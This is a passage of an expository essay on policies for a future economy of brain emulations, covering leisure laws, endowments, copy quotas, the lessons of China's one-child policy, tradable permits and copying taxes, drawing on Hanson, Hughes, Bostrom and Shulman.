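A rule for each machine would be the easiest to check, because inspectors would only have to confirm that every computer running emulations spent 30% of its cycles on leisure, without tracing who was copied from whom. But the owner could rent that 30% to wealthy emulations on holiday and use the rest to run workers without a break. Of these three rules, only the one that counts from each copy's creation guarantees any free time to the copies doing the work.

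### What copies would do with the time

Even a rule without loopholes would not make copies richer. As long as anyone may create a copy, the hourly wage rises by only 43%, just enough to pay for running the copy during its leisure. Copies may still live well, because Hanson expects emulations to spend their free time in virtual worlds of spectacular comfort and beauty. He also expects their culture to value leisure, travel and variety less than ours does.

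Selection would continue too. Two families of lawyers might both take 30% of their time off, but one writes poetry while the other sleeps well, reads case law and plays tennis with clients. The second family does better work, so employers copy it more. After enough rounds of copying, nearly everyone's leisure would be a form of training or maintenance. A ban on studying during leisure wouldn't help much, since no inspector can tell whether a lawyer plays tennis for enjoyment.

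In his review of Hanson's book, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander predicted that employers would drug and alter emulations until they never wanted to think about anything except their work. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that this underrates behaviour that only looks idle. He argued that breaks seem to make people more productive whatever their motivation, that letting their minds wander helps them notice hidden problems and opportunities, and that love and sex can help them form useful relationships. He added that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding job, is the sort of person employers would want to copy more or less unchanged.

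Hanson offered no assurances about the long term. One reader objected in a comment on the post that an emulation altered to do the same work with 10% less processing power could take over an industry, so finding such alterations would be lucrative. If the reader is right, a leisure law might end up setting aside 30% of runtime as leisure for minds that would rather work.

### Checking the hours

Working-time law for humans relies on records. The European Union limits the average working week to 48 hours, and in 2019 its Court of Justice ruled that employers must have a system for measuring each worker's daily hours. People's own estimates are too inaccurate to replace such records. Fortune's *The leisure revolution that never came* (2014) cites a comparison of people's estimates with their time diaries, in which those who claimed to work 75 hours a week or more were generally off by about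 25 hours.

Computers that run emulations could log their activity automatically, and inspectors could read the logs. But a log of processor cycles doesn't show what an emulation was thinking about. A lawyer who solves a client's problem in the bath has been working, and if that time counts as leisure, her employer has an incentive to give her more of it. The law could bar contact with employers during free time so that they couldn't assign new tasks, but she could still think about the previous day's work.

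Britain lets workers opt out of the 48-hour limit on the working week. A human who opts out mainly affects themselves, but an emulation who did so could fill an entire profession with copies, so a right to leisure that copies can waive would protect hardly anyone. Hughes's limits would apply to everyone, including those who wanted to work longer.

### Consent, alteration and the freedom to quit

A copy with plenty of free time could still be held captive. Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind theft, in which someone copies them without permission, because it could lead to torture or slavery. He thinks emulations who can veto copies of themselves would feel more in control of their existence. Giulio Prisco, commenting on the debate between Hanson and Hughes, suggested that protection against mind theft might develop from the digital locks publishers use against piracy, though he expected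 crackers to find ways around them.

Requiring consent would make mind theft illegal, but it wouldn't slow selection, which works through people who are glad to be copied. Consent is also weaker for a task copy, which remembers agreeing to the job but didn't know at the time whether it would wake as the copy that had to do the work or as the original that went home.

Hughes wanted to ban loyalty drugs and chips, just as earlier governments had outlawed serfdom and company towns. Shulman describes other alterations that such a law would have to cover. Operators could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, build the next generation from the best performers and delete the rest. They could also change the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expects most of those changes to leave copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might raise output,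 and fierce competition could force firms to adopt them even at some risk of insanity. A ban on forced alteration wouldn't stop volunteers, including members of what Shulman calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations who will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. To stop them, a government would have to limit what people may do to their own minds.

The freedom to quit is harder to protect when employers keep saved copies of their workers. If an emulation resigns at three o'clock, its employer can reload the version from noon, change whatever upset it and put it back to work. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save themselves every five minutes of experience, so the employer would have many versions to choose from. A useful right to quit would have to stop employers from restarting earlier versions of an emulation that had resigned.

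Some copies might also be afraid to use the right. Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional spells in simulations that they can't tell from reality, and to behave more loyally whenever they suspect they are in one. Such a copy could suspect that a sudden chance to leave or a visit from a labour inspector is a test. A copy on a subsistence wage also can't afford to quit unless someone else provides its runtime.

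## Guaranteed computing time and starting endowments

A copy that could live without its job could refuse bad terms. A government might pay every copy a regular dividend, or it might require whoever creates a copy to give it enough wealth to live on. Bostrom objects to the dividend, arguing that a welfare programme that guaranteed emulations a minimum income and let them copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt, even if the economy grew very fast.

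Suppose output doubles every four weeks, the population doubles every week, and the government divides a fixed share of output equally. After *t* weeks, each person's dividend has changed by a factor of

2<sup>*t*/4</sup> / 2<sup>*t*</sup> = 2<sup>−3*t*/4</sup>

After twelve weeks, output is 8 times larger and the population 4,096 times larger, so the dividend has fallen to 1/512 of its original level. Even a dividend that began at 100 times running cost would fall below running cost in about nine weeks. Raising taxes from 10% of output to all of it would postpone that by about a month.

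The population couldn't keep doubling every week, because each copy needs a computer. Bostrom expects shortages to push average income down until frequent copying becomes impossible. The dividend would speed up the fall in income, because even a copy that no employer wanted could pay for its own hardware.

Human welfare states don't face this problem. Bostrom (2009) put world population growth at just over 1% a year and economic growth at about 3%. At those rates, a dividend set at a fixed share of output would rise by nearly 2% a year for each person.

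### Hughes's basic income

In his debate with Hanson, Hughes doubted that owning shares would protect people whose work had lost its value. He had money in mutual funds himself and still felt that unaccountable elites controlled his future. He wanted something more universal than stock ownership, such as a basic income guarantee, though he would also have welcomed a plan to give mutual fund shares to everyone in rich and poor countries. He thought people who expected uploading to make them poor would try to ban it, so its supporters had a practical reason to promise them security.

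Bostrom's objection doesn't defeat Hughes's proposal, because Hughes also supported limits on copying. But the income would last only as long as those limits stayed in place.

Hanson asked who would pay whom, since the most-copied emulations would be the poorest people alive when counted individually but the richest when counted by family. Humans would have much higher incomes than emulations but might still be poor relative to what they need to survive. Hughes answered that "Rich to Poor will do nicely", regardless of how many bodies people had or what they were made of.

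That answer leaves open how large the payments should be. If an emulation costs $1 a year to run and everyone gets $100 a year, one payment would keep an emulation running for a century but feed a human for a few weeks at best.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider a basic income meant to support humans who lose their jobs to AI. If digital minds, including emulations, have an equal claim to it and multiply quickly, an equal payment must fall below what a human needs. Dividing the money according to how much good it does would be no better for humans, since the amount that supports a human for a day might support a digital mind for a year. To keep humans alive on such an income, a government would have to favour them over minds with equal moral status and greater need, restrict copying, or combine the two.

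Shulman and Bostrom argue that a rule limiting the copying of digital minds need not rest on prejudice against them. They reason that if people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would limit how often they did it, because otherwise any welfare system would go bankrupt.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, repeat the warning that a universal safety net would require rules on reproduction in the short run as well as the very long run. The *Propositions* are a tentative list, and a reply in *Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* describes them as the working outline of an abandoned book.

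The two works also discuss reserving a share of resources for humans, which copying would not dilute but which would not help a copy that lost its job. The 2020 paper uses an example in which humans get 0.01% and digital minds get the rest. If the economy doubled every month, output would grow 10,000-fold in a little over 13 months, and 0.01% of it would then equal all of the original output. The later list says one can make a plausible case, though not the strongest, for leaving present-day humanity in control of perhaps 10% of all accessible resources and wealth.

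### One dividend per copy family

A government could pay one dividend to each copy family and let the members divide it. Commenters on *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, described a version of this. Each "citizen unit", whether one person or a billion copies of one person, would get the same number of votes and the same basic income, perhaps a constant fraction of the economy. A family that made another copy would have to support it.

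In the twelve-week example, a family that made no copies would see its dividend grow eightfold. If a family doubled every week, each member would end up with 1/512 of the family's original dividend, but without reducing any other family's dividend. Biological humans would also be protected, since each could count as a family of one.

Most emulations might still be poor. One commenter pointed out that the families with the most members would have the least to spend on each, and that most people would live in these large families unless such families were rare. Even if only one family in a thousand had a million members and the rest had one each, equal dividends per family would leave 99.9% of the population living on 0.1% of the money.

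Copies also drift apart, and some will want their own income and vote. Each copy that leaves its family adds another dividend. The commenter who proposed the plan suggested tying a yearly quota of departures to economic growth, and running copies very slowly or storing them while they waited for a place. Alternatively, every family might have the right to split in two once every so many years. If output doubled every four weeks, the government could afford a split every year, because output would grow about 8,000-fold between splits. At 3% growth, each yearly split would cut the dividend almost in half.

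Another commenter worried about members who couldn't leave. If a family may end its members without penalty, it can threaten them with death to make them accept anything else. The proposer suggested an equivalent of child protective services, with foster families for abused copies. Officials would then have to investigate how families treat their members, which would make the plan much less simple.

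### A fund paid by the maker

Shulman and Bostrom mention another possibility, which is that anyone who wants to create a mind must first post a bond large enough to meet its needs. The population then can't outgrow the money set aside for it. If a copy costs *c* a year to run and its fund earns interest at a rate *r* after inflation, the fund needed to run it forever is

*E* = *c* / *r*

At 3% interest, that is 33 years' running cost. Growth could make it far cheaper. Hanson thinks an emulation economy might double every month. If interest rates kept pace with that growth, *r* would be about 0.69 a month (the natural logarithm of 2), and a little over six weeks' running cost would buy a permanent income.

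Interest might keep pace because, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain, people who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. According to a discussion of *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, this requires that extra consumption be worth less to people who already consume a lot. Copies on a subsistence wage aren't getting richer, so the argument applies mainly to people who own capital. High returns on new hardware could still keep interest rates up.

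The fund would not keep wages from falling. In the contract lawyer's calculation, a full endowment makes *rE* equal to the running cost, so a copy could survive without a wage. But the fund would raise the price of making a copy, and the increase would matter more for shorter jobs. An employer who wants a copy for ten years would hardly notice an extra six weeks' running cost. For a task copy that works for one hour, six weeks' running cost is over 1,000 times the cost of the hour. A full endowment at 3% interest would be nearly 300,000 times that cost.

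Few employers would use task copies on those terms. Employers would go back to using them if the law refunded the money when a copy ended, but then every employer would gain by ending copies early. To avoid this, a government would have to leave the money with the copy or, if the copy ended, put it into a common pool.

### When growth stops or prices change

A fund sized for an economy that doubles monthly would be much too small once growth slowed. If interest fell to 3%, the fund's income would cover only about 1/280 of the copy's running cost. At zero interest, the fund would support the copy for six weeks before it ran out. *The arithmetic of retirement income* (Quiggin 2020) describes the same problem for human pensions, in which retirees can only spend down their savings when safe investments earn nothing after inflation.

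Monthly doubling couldn't last long. Output would grow 4,096-fold in one year and nearly 17 million-fold in two. Bostrom estimates that even settling space at the speed of light would add resources only roughly in proportion to the square of time. Growth would then slow to 2% a year after a century and 0.2% after a millennium.

A somewhat larger fund could solve the problem if growth lasted long enough. Suppose the maker pays in twice the minimum, or about twelve and a half weeks' running cost. Half of it covers the copy's bills while the other half doubles every month. After about eight months the fund holds 33 years' running cost, enough for a 3% return to cover the bills. A copy made less than eight months before growth stopped would not have enough.

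Running costs may change as well. If they change at a rate *p* a year, the formula becomes

*E* = *c* / (*r* − *p*)

provided that *r* is greater than *p*. If computer prices halved every two years and brought all running costs down with them, *p* would be about −35%, and a fund earning 3% would need to hold only 2.7 years' running cost. But costs might rise. Shulman and Bostrom expect natural resources to become the limiting factor as digital minds multiply, which could make energy and sites for computers more expensive. If running costs rose by 2% a year, the fund would need 100 years' cost. If they rose by 3%, no fund earning 3% would last forever.

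The maker could reduce this risk by giving the copy a computer and a share in a power plant instead of money. The computer would eventually wear out, so the copy would still need savings to replace it.

### Slow retirement

A copy that runs more slowly can live longer in calendar time on the same money. Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* that slowing down further saves little once storage is the main cost, because computing costs fall in line with speed but a copy's memories take up the same amount of storage at any speed. Using rough estimates of the brain's memory and computing needs, Hanson put the slowest worthwhile speed between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth.

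A law might guarantee every copy retirement at a thousandth of human speed. While the economy doubled every month, funding each retirement would cost about as much as one hour of full-speed runtime. That would double the cost of a copy made for an hour-long task. It would use up most of the twofold or threefold saving that Hanson expects from task copies, though some employers might still use them. At 3% annual interest, funding each retirement would cost about as much as 12 days of full-speed runtime.

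Slow retirees would experience little of the time they had been promised. At a thousandth of human speed, a calendar month would feel like 44 minutes. At Hanson's middle estimate, a thousand years would feel like about three seconds. Grace comments that "immortality looks a lot like dying" at such speeds.

They would also depend on other people to keep their computers safe for a very long time. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and confiscations happened as often as they have historically, but on digital timescales, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them to live a normal human lifespan. If people now face one such upheaval a century and history sped up a thousandfold, there would be one about every five weeks. A copy retired at a thousandth of human speed would experience one roughly every 53 minutes of its own time.

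Fast copies have trouble saving enough to retire without slowing down. Hanson (1994) noted that interest rates seem smaller to a fast upload. For a copy running at 1,000 times human speed, money that doubles every month takes 83 years of experience to double. To live at that speed permanently, the copy would need a fund equal to the cost of about 120 years of experience.

### A right to be archived

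An archived copy needs even fewer resources, because it uses storage but no processing. Shulman and Bostrom predict economic pressure to delete obsolete minds and run more productive ones on the same hardware. A right to be archived would let employers switch copies off but not delete them.

In the *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman recommend something similar for today's most advanced AI systems. Developers would ideally save a system's full state whenever they shut an instance down, and might reasonably spend about 0.1% of its running budget on storage. Society could then compensate the system once strict safety measures were no longer needed.

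If storing the full state of every instance is too expensive, Bostrom and Shulman suggest keeping enough information to reconstruct it, such as the original model and all its inputs. This would be an unpleasant method to use on emulations, because an operator would have to run a copy's life again from the beginning to recover its final state. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience, so a copy that had suffered would suffer again.

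Storage does a copy little good unless someone eventually pays to run it, but a small investment could provide the money. If the maker invested one day's running cost and it doubled every month, in less than six months the fund could pay to run the copy at full speed forever, ignoring the cost of storage. At 3% annual interest, the copy would have to wait more than 300 years.

### Keeping the endowment

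A copy that spends all the income from its fund has no more money after a year than it started with. If the economy doubled every month, the copy's share of total wealth would by then have fallen to 1/4,096 of its original size. The copy could still live as well as before unless richer minds had bid up the price of energy or hardware. To keep its share, it would have to reinvest all its income.

A mind given a starting endowment might still be robbed of it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a future in which most humans are "idle rentiers" who scrape by on savings or state subsidies. *Superintelligence 18* says this is not especially likely, since humans with some capital should do well unless others steal it or talk them out of it, or their population grows too fast. Bostrom's 2004 paper argues that more productive minds could rob eudaemonic agents in a coup or in many small attacks,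 or could persuade governments to pass laws in their own favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but he expects that, being less productive, they would lose more than they gained.

A commenter on *Video Robin Hanson uploads economics 101* asked how investors would get their money out if emulations refused to honour the debt. Another replied with Hanson's argument that workers could rob retirees today but don't, because people who haven't retired are not a real political coalition. The comparison is only somewhat reassuring, because today's workers expect to retire and a task copy with an hour to live doesn't. Guaranteed slow retirement might help by giving every working copy a reason to protect people who live on old savings.

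Copies might change the rules by voting. Shulman and Bostrom point out that with one vote per mind, digital minds could control welfare payments and property law, and whoever could afford the most copies might win an election. They suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share one vote with their copies.

Some copies would give their endowments away. Suppose John Smith, the emulation from Hanson's example who wants 10,000 workers, pays the required fund for his first copy. The copy shares his ambitions, so it hands the money back, and John uses it to fund the next one. One fund could pass through all 10,000 copies and leave each with nothing. Lenders could get the same result by making loans that a copy repays from its fund.

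The law could prevent this by giving copies runtime that they can't sell, lend, pledge or leave to anyone else. A copy might still choose when to use it and how fast to run. The drawback is that a copy couldn't swap half its runtime for something it valued more.

Non-transferable runtime would keep John's copies alive, but they could spend all of it working for him without pay. If taxes funded the runtime, the public would be subsidising his business. Selection would favour families that used their runtime this way. The government could forbid work during guaranteed runtime, but that rule would be as hard to enforce as a leisure law.

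A family's skills are also a kind of endowment, and one member can sell them. If a lawyer lets a rival firm copy her, the firm can make as many copies of her as it wants, and the rest of her family may lose their income. Bostrom and Shulman think the law might have to restrict such sales so that training remains worth investing in. This restriction would protect the family, but it would also limit what each member may do with her own mind.

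Private generosity probably wouldn't provide enough endowments. Bostrom imagines a million people who all want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future. They would be better off if everyone paid into a conservation fund, but each knows that their own contribution would make almost no difference. They therefore spend their money on other things, and the eudaemonic agents disappear.

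## Copy quotas, copying taxes and subsidies for valued ways of life

If private giving won't keep eudaemonic agents in existence, a government could try to control selection. Bostrom thinks a society can do this only by stopping other kinds of mind from arising or by changing conditions so that eudaemonic agents prosper. He rejects the view that we should accept whichever minds win just because they are fitter. If a plague killed every mammal, the germ would have proved fitter, but that wouldn't make the outcome good.

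An operator can catch copying errors by checking that a copy matches the original before running it, but minds also change after copying. They learn, pick up new ideas and enhance themselves, and modules from different minds may behave unpredictably when combined. Bostrom thinks that preventing all of this might require a completely static society, which he considers undesirable in itself. He suggests a milder safeguard for individuals, in which an emulation that plans to alter itself first appoints an unaltered copy as overseer, with the power to reverse the change.

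An overseer would help people who fear drifting by accident, but not address those who already want to work all the time. Bostrom assumes that some humans alive today would upload, copy themselves many times and happily give up leisure, and that their copies would come to dominate even if no mind ever changed. He sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people, so he calls prevention a "non-starter" as the main strategy. He would still use it against specific dangers, for example by banning powerful artificial intelligences with goals hostile to human values.

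The remaining option is to change which ways of life are profitable. Laws and customs already affect who thrives, so Bostrom doesn't regard this as propping up the unfit. A government also wouldn't have to favour eudaemonic agents everywhere, since robots without feelings could do useful work for them.

### Bans and fixed quotas

The bluntest measure is a ban on copying. Hanson predicted in 1994 that voters might demand one when competing with "machine-people" with strange values. A ban would keep emulations' wages high and stop selection among families, except through illegal copies. It would harm everyone who would have bought the copies' work, owners of capital, and the copies themselves, if people who never exist can lose anything.

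A quota keeps some of the gains from copying. It would have to apply to each original person, because a few willing people could fill any cap on the total number of copies. In their debate, Hanson and Hughes disagreed about whether limits on copying were acceptable. Hughes thought that reproductive rights had to be balanced against others, such as the right to life and liberty, and that controls on emulations' reproduction would make perfect sense.

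An equal quota that nobody can sell stops families from outgrowing one another once they reach the limit. How much selection it prevents depends on how high the limit is. Suppose one person in a hundred wants as many copies as the law allows and everyone else wants none. The eager 1% will make up about 9% of the population if each person may have ten minds, counting the original, and about 91% if each may have 1,000.

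Selection would also continue inside each family. If one of a family's ten members works harder than the rest, the family can archive another member and give its place to a second copy of the hard worker. If the family kept doing this, the hard worker and its copies would fill all ten places. To protect members who enjoy their leisure, and not only families, the quota would have to restrict replacements too.

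A quota on the number of copies would not limit labour, because ten minds running at 1,000 times human speed can do the work of 10,000 people. The law would have to cap the total runtime of all copies of the same original instead. It would also need a rule for minds assembled from several people's modules, because such minds have no single original.

Employers would pay more under a quota and often get less skilled workers, because the best lawyer's permitted copies could serve only a limited number of clients. But the workforce would be more varied. Hanson expects free copying to produce far more male than female emulations, because he thinks men dominate the extremes of achievement from which employers would choose. Equal quotas would keep the mix closer to that of the people originally scanned.

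### What happened under China's one-child policy

Hanson told Hughes that keeping emulations' wages up would take population controls "far more Draconian" than China's. From 1979 to 2015, China limited many couples to one child, with a growing list of exemptions.

China's one-child policy had a smaller effect on births than its severity suggests. SCCEI's *Fertility Fell Sharply in China Recent Decades*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, describes a 2025 study in which Hongbin Li and Xinzheng Shi used data on nearly 4 million women to compare the Han majority with ethnic minorities, whom the policy largely exempted. They concluded that the policy explained about 38% of the fall in fertility during the 1980s. It reduced the chance of a second birth by 15.5 percentage points among women who had finished senior high school, but by only 0.8 points among illiterate women. City dwellers risked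 more by breaking the policy, including the loss of jobs in state firms.

Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the “one-child policy” in China*, found an even smaller effect. They used a weighted mix of countries that had resembled China before the policy to estimate what would have happened without it. By their account, most of the fall in the birth rate came from a milder programme that began in 1973, with later marriage, longer gaps between births and a limit of two or three children. Goodkind (2019), in *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”*, objected that their choice of characteristics for matching countries was subjective and led them to underestimate the effect of birth planning.

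On either estimate, schooling, city life and the cost of raising children also gave Chinese parents reasons to want smaller families. A copy quota would have no such help, because the more it raised wages above running costs, the more a family would gain from an extra copy.

Enforcement also depended on officials' interests. *Bureaucratic Incentives and Effectiveness of the One Child Policy in China* reports that the birth rate declined very little at first, then fell by more than a third in the early 1990s. It links this fall to a rule that denied promotion to officials who failed to enforce the policy.

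Some parents got around China's one-child policy by registering children of different ages as twins, while others took fertility drugs to have twins. *One-Child Policy and the Rise of Man-Made Twins* (Huang, Lei and Zhao, 2014) found that reported twin births rose from 3.5 to 7.5 per thousand between the late 1960s and the early 2000s, and attributed at least a third of the increase to the policy. In one set of villages in Yunnan province, officials found that 18 of the 23 pairs of twins reported as born in 1999 were false. If a copy quota exempted backups, families might similarly register running copies as backups.

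Many local governments fined parents for extra children, but the fines had the least effect on parents who couldn't pay them. Chen, Xu and Xu (2024), in *Family planning and fertility inequality*, explain that cities set fines in proportion to average income so that they would hurt rich and poor alike. But a family can't pay more than it has, so poor families often escaped part of the fine and had more reason to exceed the limit. Li and Zhang, in *Fines, Limited Liability and Fertility*, found evidence in rural China that the size of the fine did not affect births in poor households.

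A copy earning a subsistence wage has even less to lose than a poor farmer, so fines for illegal copying would have to fall on whoever paid for the copy or owned the computer it ran on. Officials would first have to find that computer.

The policy's worst effects came from its enforcement and from parents' responses to it. Gietel-Basten and colleagues list forced abortions, sterilisations and hidden children among the criticisms. Parents limited to one child often wanted a boy, and *How does the two-child policy affect the sex ratio at birth* (Fan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) attributes the resulting imbalance between the sexes to the policy. Emulations allowed a limited number of copies might similarly keep only the versions of themselves that earned the most.

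China also punished the children, barring those born outside the quota from subsidised state schools. An illegal copy poses a harder problem, because deleting it would kill a person and letting it run would reward whoever made it. A government might let the copy live and deduct its runtime from the family's future quota, but this would work only if the family had some quota left.

### Permits that people can sell

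In 1964 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a market in licences to have children. De la Croix and Gosseries quote the plan in full in *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (2006). Each girl would receive a certificate for about 2.2 children, divided into tenths of a child that she could use, sell or give away. Boulding expected rich people and people who loved children to buy from "the poor, the nuns, the maiden aunts". He thought this would make incomes more equal, since the rich would spend their money on large families while the poor had few children and grew richer.

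A government could give each original person similar permits for runtime. Copies would get none of their own, because otherwise every new copy would raise the limit.

If copying permits could be traded, selection would return. In the earlier example of the contract lawyers, most refuse to make a copy at a wage under 60, while a handful agree at 12. If the cap on the total holds the wage at 60, a willing lawyer can pay up to 48 a year for a permit and still leave her copy with 12. A reluctant lawyer gains nothing by using her permit, so she sells it. The handful end up with nearly all the permits, and their copies fill the profession just as they would under a simple cap on the total.

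Competition among the buyers would push the price of a permit towards 48. Most of what a copy earned would then go to people who had chosen not to copy themselves, and the copy would live as poorly as without a cap.

In De la Croix and Gosseries's model of the human case, whether trade in permits helps the poor depends on the price. Poor parents initially have more children than rich ones because they lose less in wages when they spend time on children. While permits are cheap, this pattern continues, so the poor buy permits from the rich and trading widens the income gap. Once permits are expensive enough, poor parents have fewer children than rich ones and become sellers.

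In a simulation based on data from 158 countries, countries traded permits to have children under a worldwide scheme. The average started at 1.38 children per person. Trading helped rich countries when the target was 1.2, but helped poor countries when the target was 1. Poor countries gained overall in both cases, because having fewer children left their people more time to work.

Among emulations, a high permit price is less likely to reverse the trade. A human child costs its parents money for years, while a copy can start work immediately and help to pay for its own permit. The families able to bid the most will always be those whose members earn the most beyond what they insist on keeping.

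How a government hands out the first permits also matters. De la Croix and Gosseries found that giving countries permits in proportion to their existing birth rates would help poor countries, where birth rates are higher. With emulations, this rule would give the most permits to the families that had copied themselves most before the law began, and a few weeks' warning could set off a rush to copy. The usual solution is to choose a base date from before anyone had thought of the scheme.

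Permits make illegal copies easier to deal with. David Heer, who refined Boulding's plan in 1975, suggested that the government buy and retire permits to match the number of unlicensed babies. A government that did the same for illegal copies could keep to the overall limit without deleting anyone. The public would pay for the permits, though, so the government would still need to fine the people responsible.

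### A tax on each copy

Hanson thought that if voters forced politicians to act, the politicians should tax emulations and copies instead of banning them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but faster than in a world without emulations. He acknowledged that the government would have to identify the losers, and that political systems have often missed bargains that would have benefited everyone.

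A yearly tax on each copy would add to the running cost that its wages must cover. If a copy needs $1 a year and the tax is $9, nobody will make one for a job that pays less than $10 a year. The copy still keeps $1, so employers and their customers bear most of the tax. A minimum wage of $10 a year would leave the same number of jobs, but the extra $9 would go to the copy instead of the government, and a lender could then take it through debt.

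A tax that greatly reduces copying may raise little money. If the elasticity of labour demand is 3, a 50-cent tax raises the most. It leaves about 30% of the copies and brings in about 15% of the original wage bill. A $9 tax, like a $10 wage floor, leaves one copy in a thousand and brings in less than 1% of that wage bill. A government that came to depend on the revenue would therefore want to keep the tax low and the population large. Li and Zhang describe something similar in China, where local governments that wanted money from fines set them lower to encourage richer households to have extra children and pay.

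The government could instead charge a one-time fee when someone makes a copy. Existing copies would gain, because the fee would protect them from new competitors. Task copies would become much more expensive, since the maker would pay the same fee whether the copy worked for an hour or a lifetime.

None of these taxes would do much to limit selection if every copy paid the same amount. With a tax of 20 a year, willing lawyers would make copies once the wage reached 32 and reluctant ones only once it reached 80, so the willing would still outcompete them. A tax that rose with the size of the family would work better. Suppose the yearly tax on each copy rose by 1 for every 1,000 copies in its family. At a wage of 60, a willing lawyer's family would stop growing at about 48,000 copies, and reluctant lawyers could then compete.

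Hanson also warned that especially heavy taxes on emulations might be unwise. He thought the best way to prevent a revolt was to let them live, work and trade with everyone else under the same institutions. A country that taxed copies heavily might also lose the copies' work to countries that didn't.

### Whether a new copy harms the others

A tax would be easier to justify if each new copy harmed people who had no say in its creation. Hanson argued in 1994 that falling incomes would not be bad from the point of view of the most-copied emulations, because their choices would show that they preferred many poorer copies to a single richer one. In *Re: Upload Economics*, a message to an email list, Finney (2000) doubted that their choices would show such a preference.

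Finney compared a thousand copies earning $1 million each with a million copies earning $1,000 each. Every emulation might prefer the first situation, yet each might reasonably agree to make one or two more copies of itself. Each new copy would slightly lower everyone else's wages, and the combined effect of these decisions would be the second situation. He suspected that the gains would go to people who had not uploaded.

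In his reply, Hanson (2000) called this a pecuniary externality, meaning a harm that works only through prices. When a firm makes a better product, its competitors lose sales, but economists don't normally count this as a net loss to society, because customers gain.

In Finney's figures, the copies earn $1 billion in total whether there are 1,000 or 1,001 of them. When the new copy starts work, the others lose about $1,000 each, or almost $1 million altogether, and the new copy earns almost $1 million. Employers get the new copy's work without paying more in total. Society gains the value of that work, minus the new copy's running cost.

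But the copies as a group gain nothing and have one more member to support. Both men were therefore right about part of the problem. Copying can make society richer while making the copies poorer, so a wage cut of this kind does not show that there are too many copies in the economist's usual sense.

Another member of the list, Robert Bradbury, objected that people don't expect to compete with their own children and would want a large return before they accepted it. Hanson (2000) replied that in the simplest models the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still be better off. He admitted that the winners usually don't compensate the losers, but thought people could protect themselves by owning a wide range of assets.

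The case for copying is weaker without compensation. An extra dollar probably matters more to a copy near subsistence than to a shareholder, so a change that increases total wealth could still do more harm than good. Hanson said opponents of population growth mostly have to assume the goal is to maximise wealth per person, however few people that leaves. But someone could also object because they care more about the poorest, or because they don't count creating a new life as a benefit.

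Compensation would have to go to people who existed before the change, since payments to new copies would encourage more copying.

Some harms from copying don't work through prices, so they would exist even if wages never fell. Where everyone gets an equal dividend, a new copy takes a share that its maker doesn't pay for. And if copying drives out eudaemonic agents whom millions of people would like to preserve, no gain to buyers offsets those people's loss. These harms justify a tax even on Hanson's reasoning.

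### Whom to count as poor

In a footnote to his 1994 proposal, Hanson wrote that a tax on copies would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich "if one counted per upload copy". Counting by family could reverse the result, as the following invented figures show.

| | Yearly income of each mind | Yearly income of the family | Income divided by cost of living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a million-copy family | $1 | $1 million | 1 |
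| Emulation that never copied itself | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1,000 |
| Biological human with no copies | $10,000 | $10,000 | 0.8 |

A different party comes last in each column. The emulation that never copied itself has the lowest family income, although one year's pay would cover the cost of running it for a thousand years. In his debate with Hughes, Hanson added the emulations that a quota would prevent from existing, which have no income at all. He also asked whether a human who owns little but has a rare and valuable skill counts as rich.

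The argument for counting by family is that the founder could choose how many copies to make. *Racing Toward The Spike* quotes Hanson as saying that people who limited their copying could turn a small initial sum into fabulous wealth for a few descendants. If two people start with the same savings and one spends everything on copies, it seems odd to tax the other because those copies are poor. Each copy also remembers making the decision, unlike a human child.

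But a copy can't live on its relatives' income unless they share it. Hughes broadly agreed with Hanson that copies should count separately, but he could imagine one consciousness spread across many bodies so tightly linked that separate selves never formed. It would make sense to count that as one person.

Hanson leaned towards giving some weight to humans' higher cost of living, but much less weight if they could become emulations and refused. Hughes compared this to disability. He supported laws that require employers to accommodate disabled workers, but thought the moral case for them would weaken if people turned down a cure. He also worried about treating everyone who stayed biological as undeserving.

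Hanson observed that people seem to care most about income differences between families in the same country, and less about the larger differences between countries or within families. These feelings don't clearly apply to copies, because a million copies of one person might resemble a family or a small nation.

A government could allot copying quotas by family, so that nobody gains a larger quota by copying, but assess hardship separately for each copy. A tax on a large family could then pay for help to that family's own poorest members.

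### Taxing stripped-down minds to support eudaemonic ones

Quotas and copying taxes limit the number of copies regardless of what sort of mind is being copied. Bostrom's own proposal addresses the sort of mind directly. A ban on outsourcing mental faculties to hired modules would prevent the world of the Mindless Outsourcers, but it would also rule out the most efficient way to do many tasks. He prefers to tax outsourcing and use the money to subsidise eudaemonic minds. Firms would then outsource only where it saved them more than the tax.

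The size of the tax would depend on how many minds needed support. Suppose a stripped-down mind can do a job for 60 and a eudaemonic mind needs 100. To make them equally competitive, the tax and the subsidy must add up to 40. If 90% of workers are stripped down, a tax of 4 on each pays for a subsidy of 36 for each eudaemonic worker. If the groups are equal in size, the tax and the subsidy must each be 20. If 90% of workers are eudaemonic, the tax must be 36. The owners and customers of firms that use stripped-down minds would pay at first, but the cost would spread to most of the economy as eudaemonic minds did more of the work.

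A tax that is too high could defeat its purpose, because a small share of a large economy can be worth more than all of a small one. If efficient machines make the economy a hundred times larger, eudaemonic agents with 10% of it have ten times as much as they would have had without the machines.

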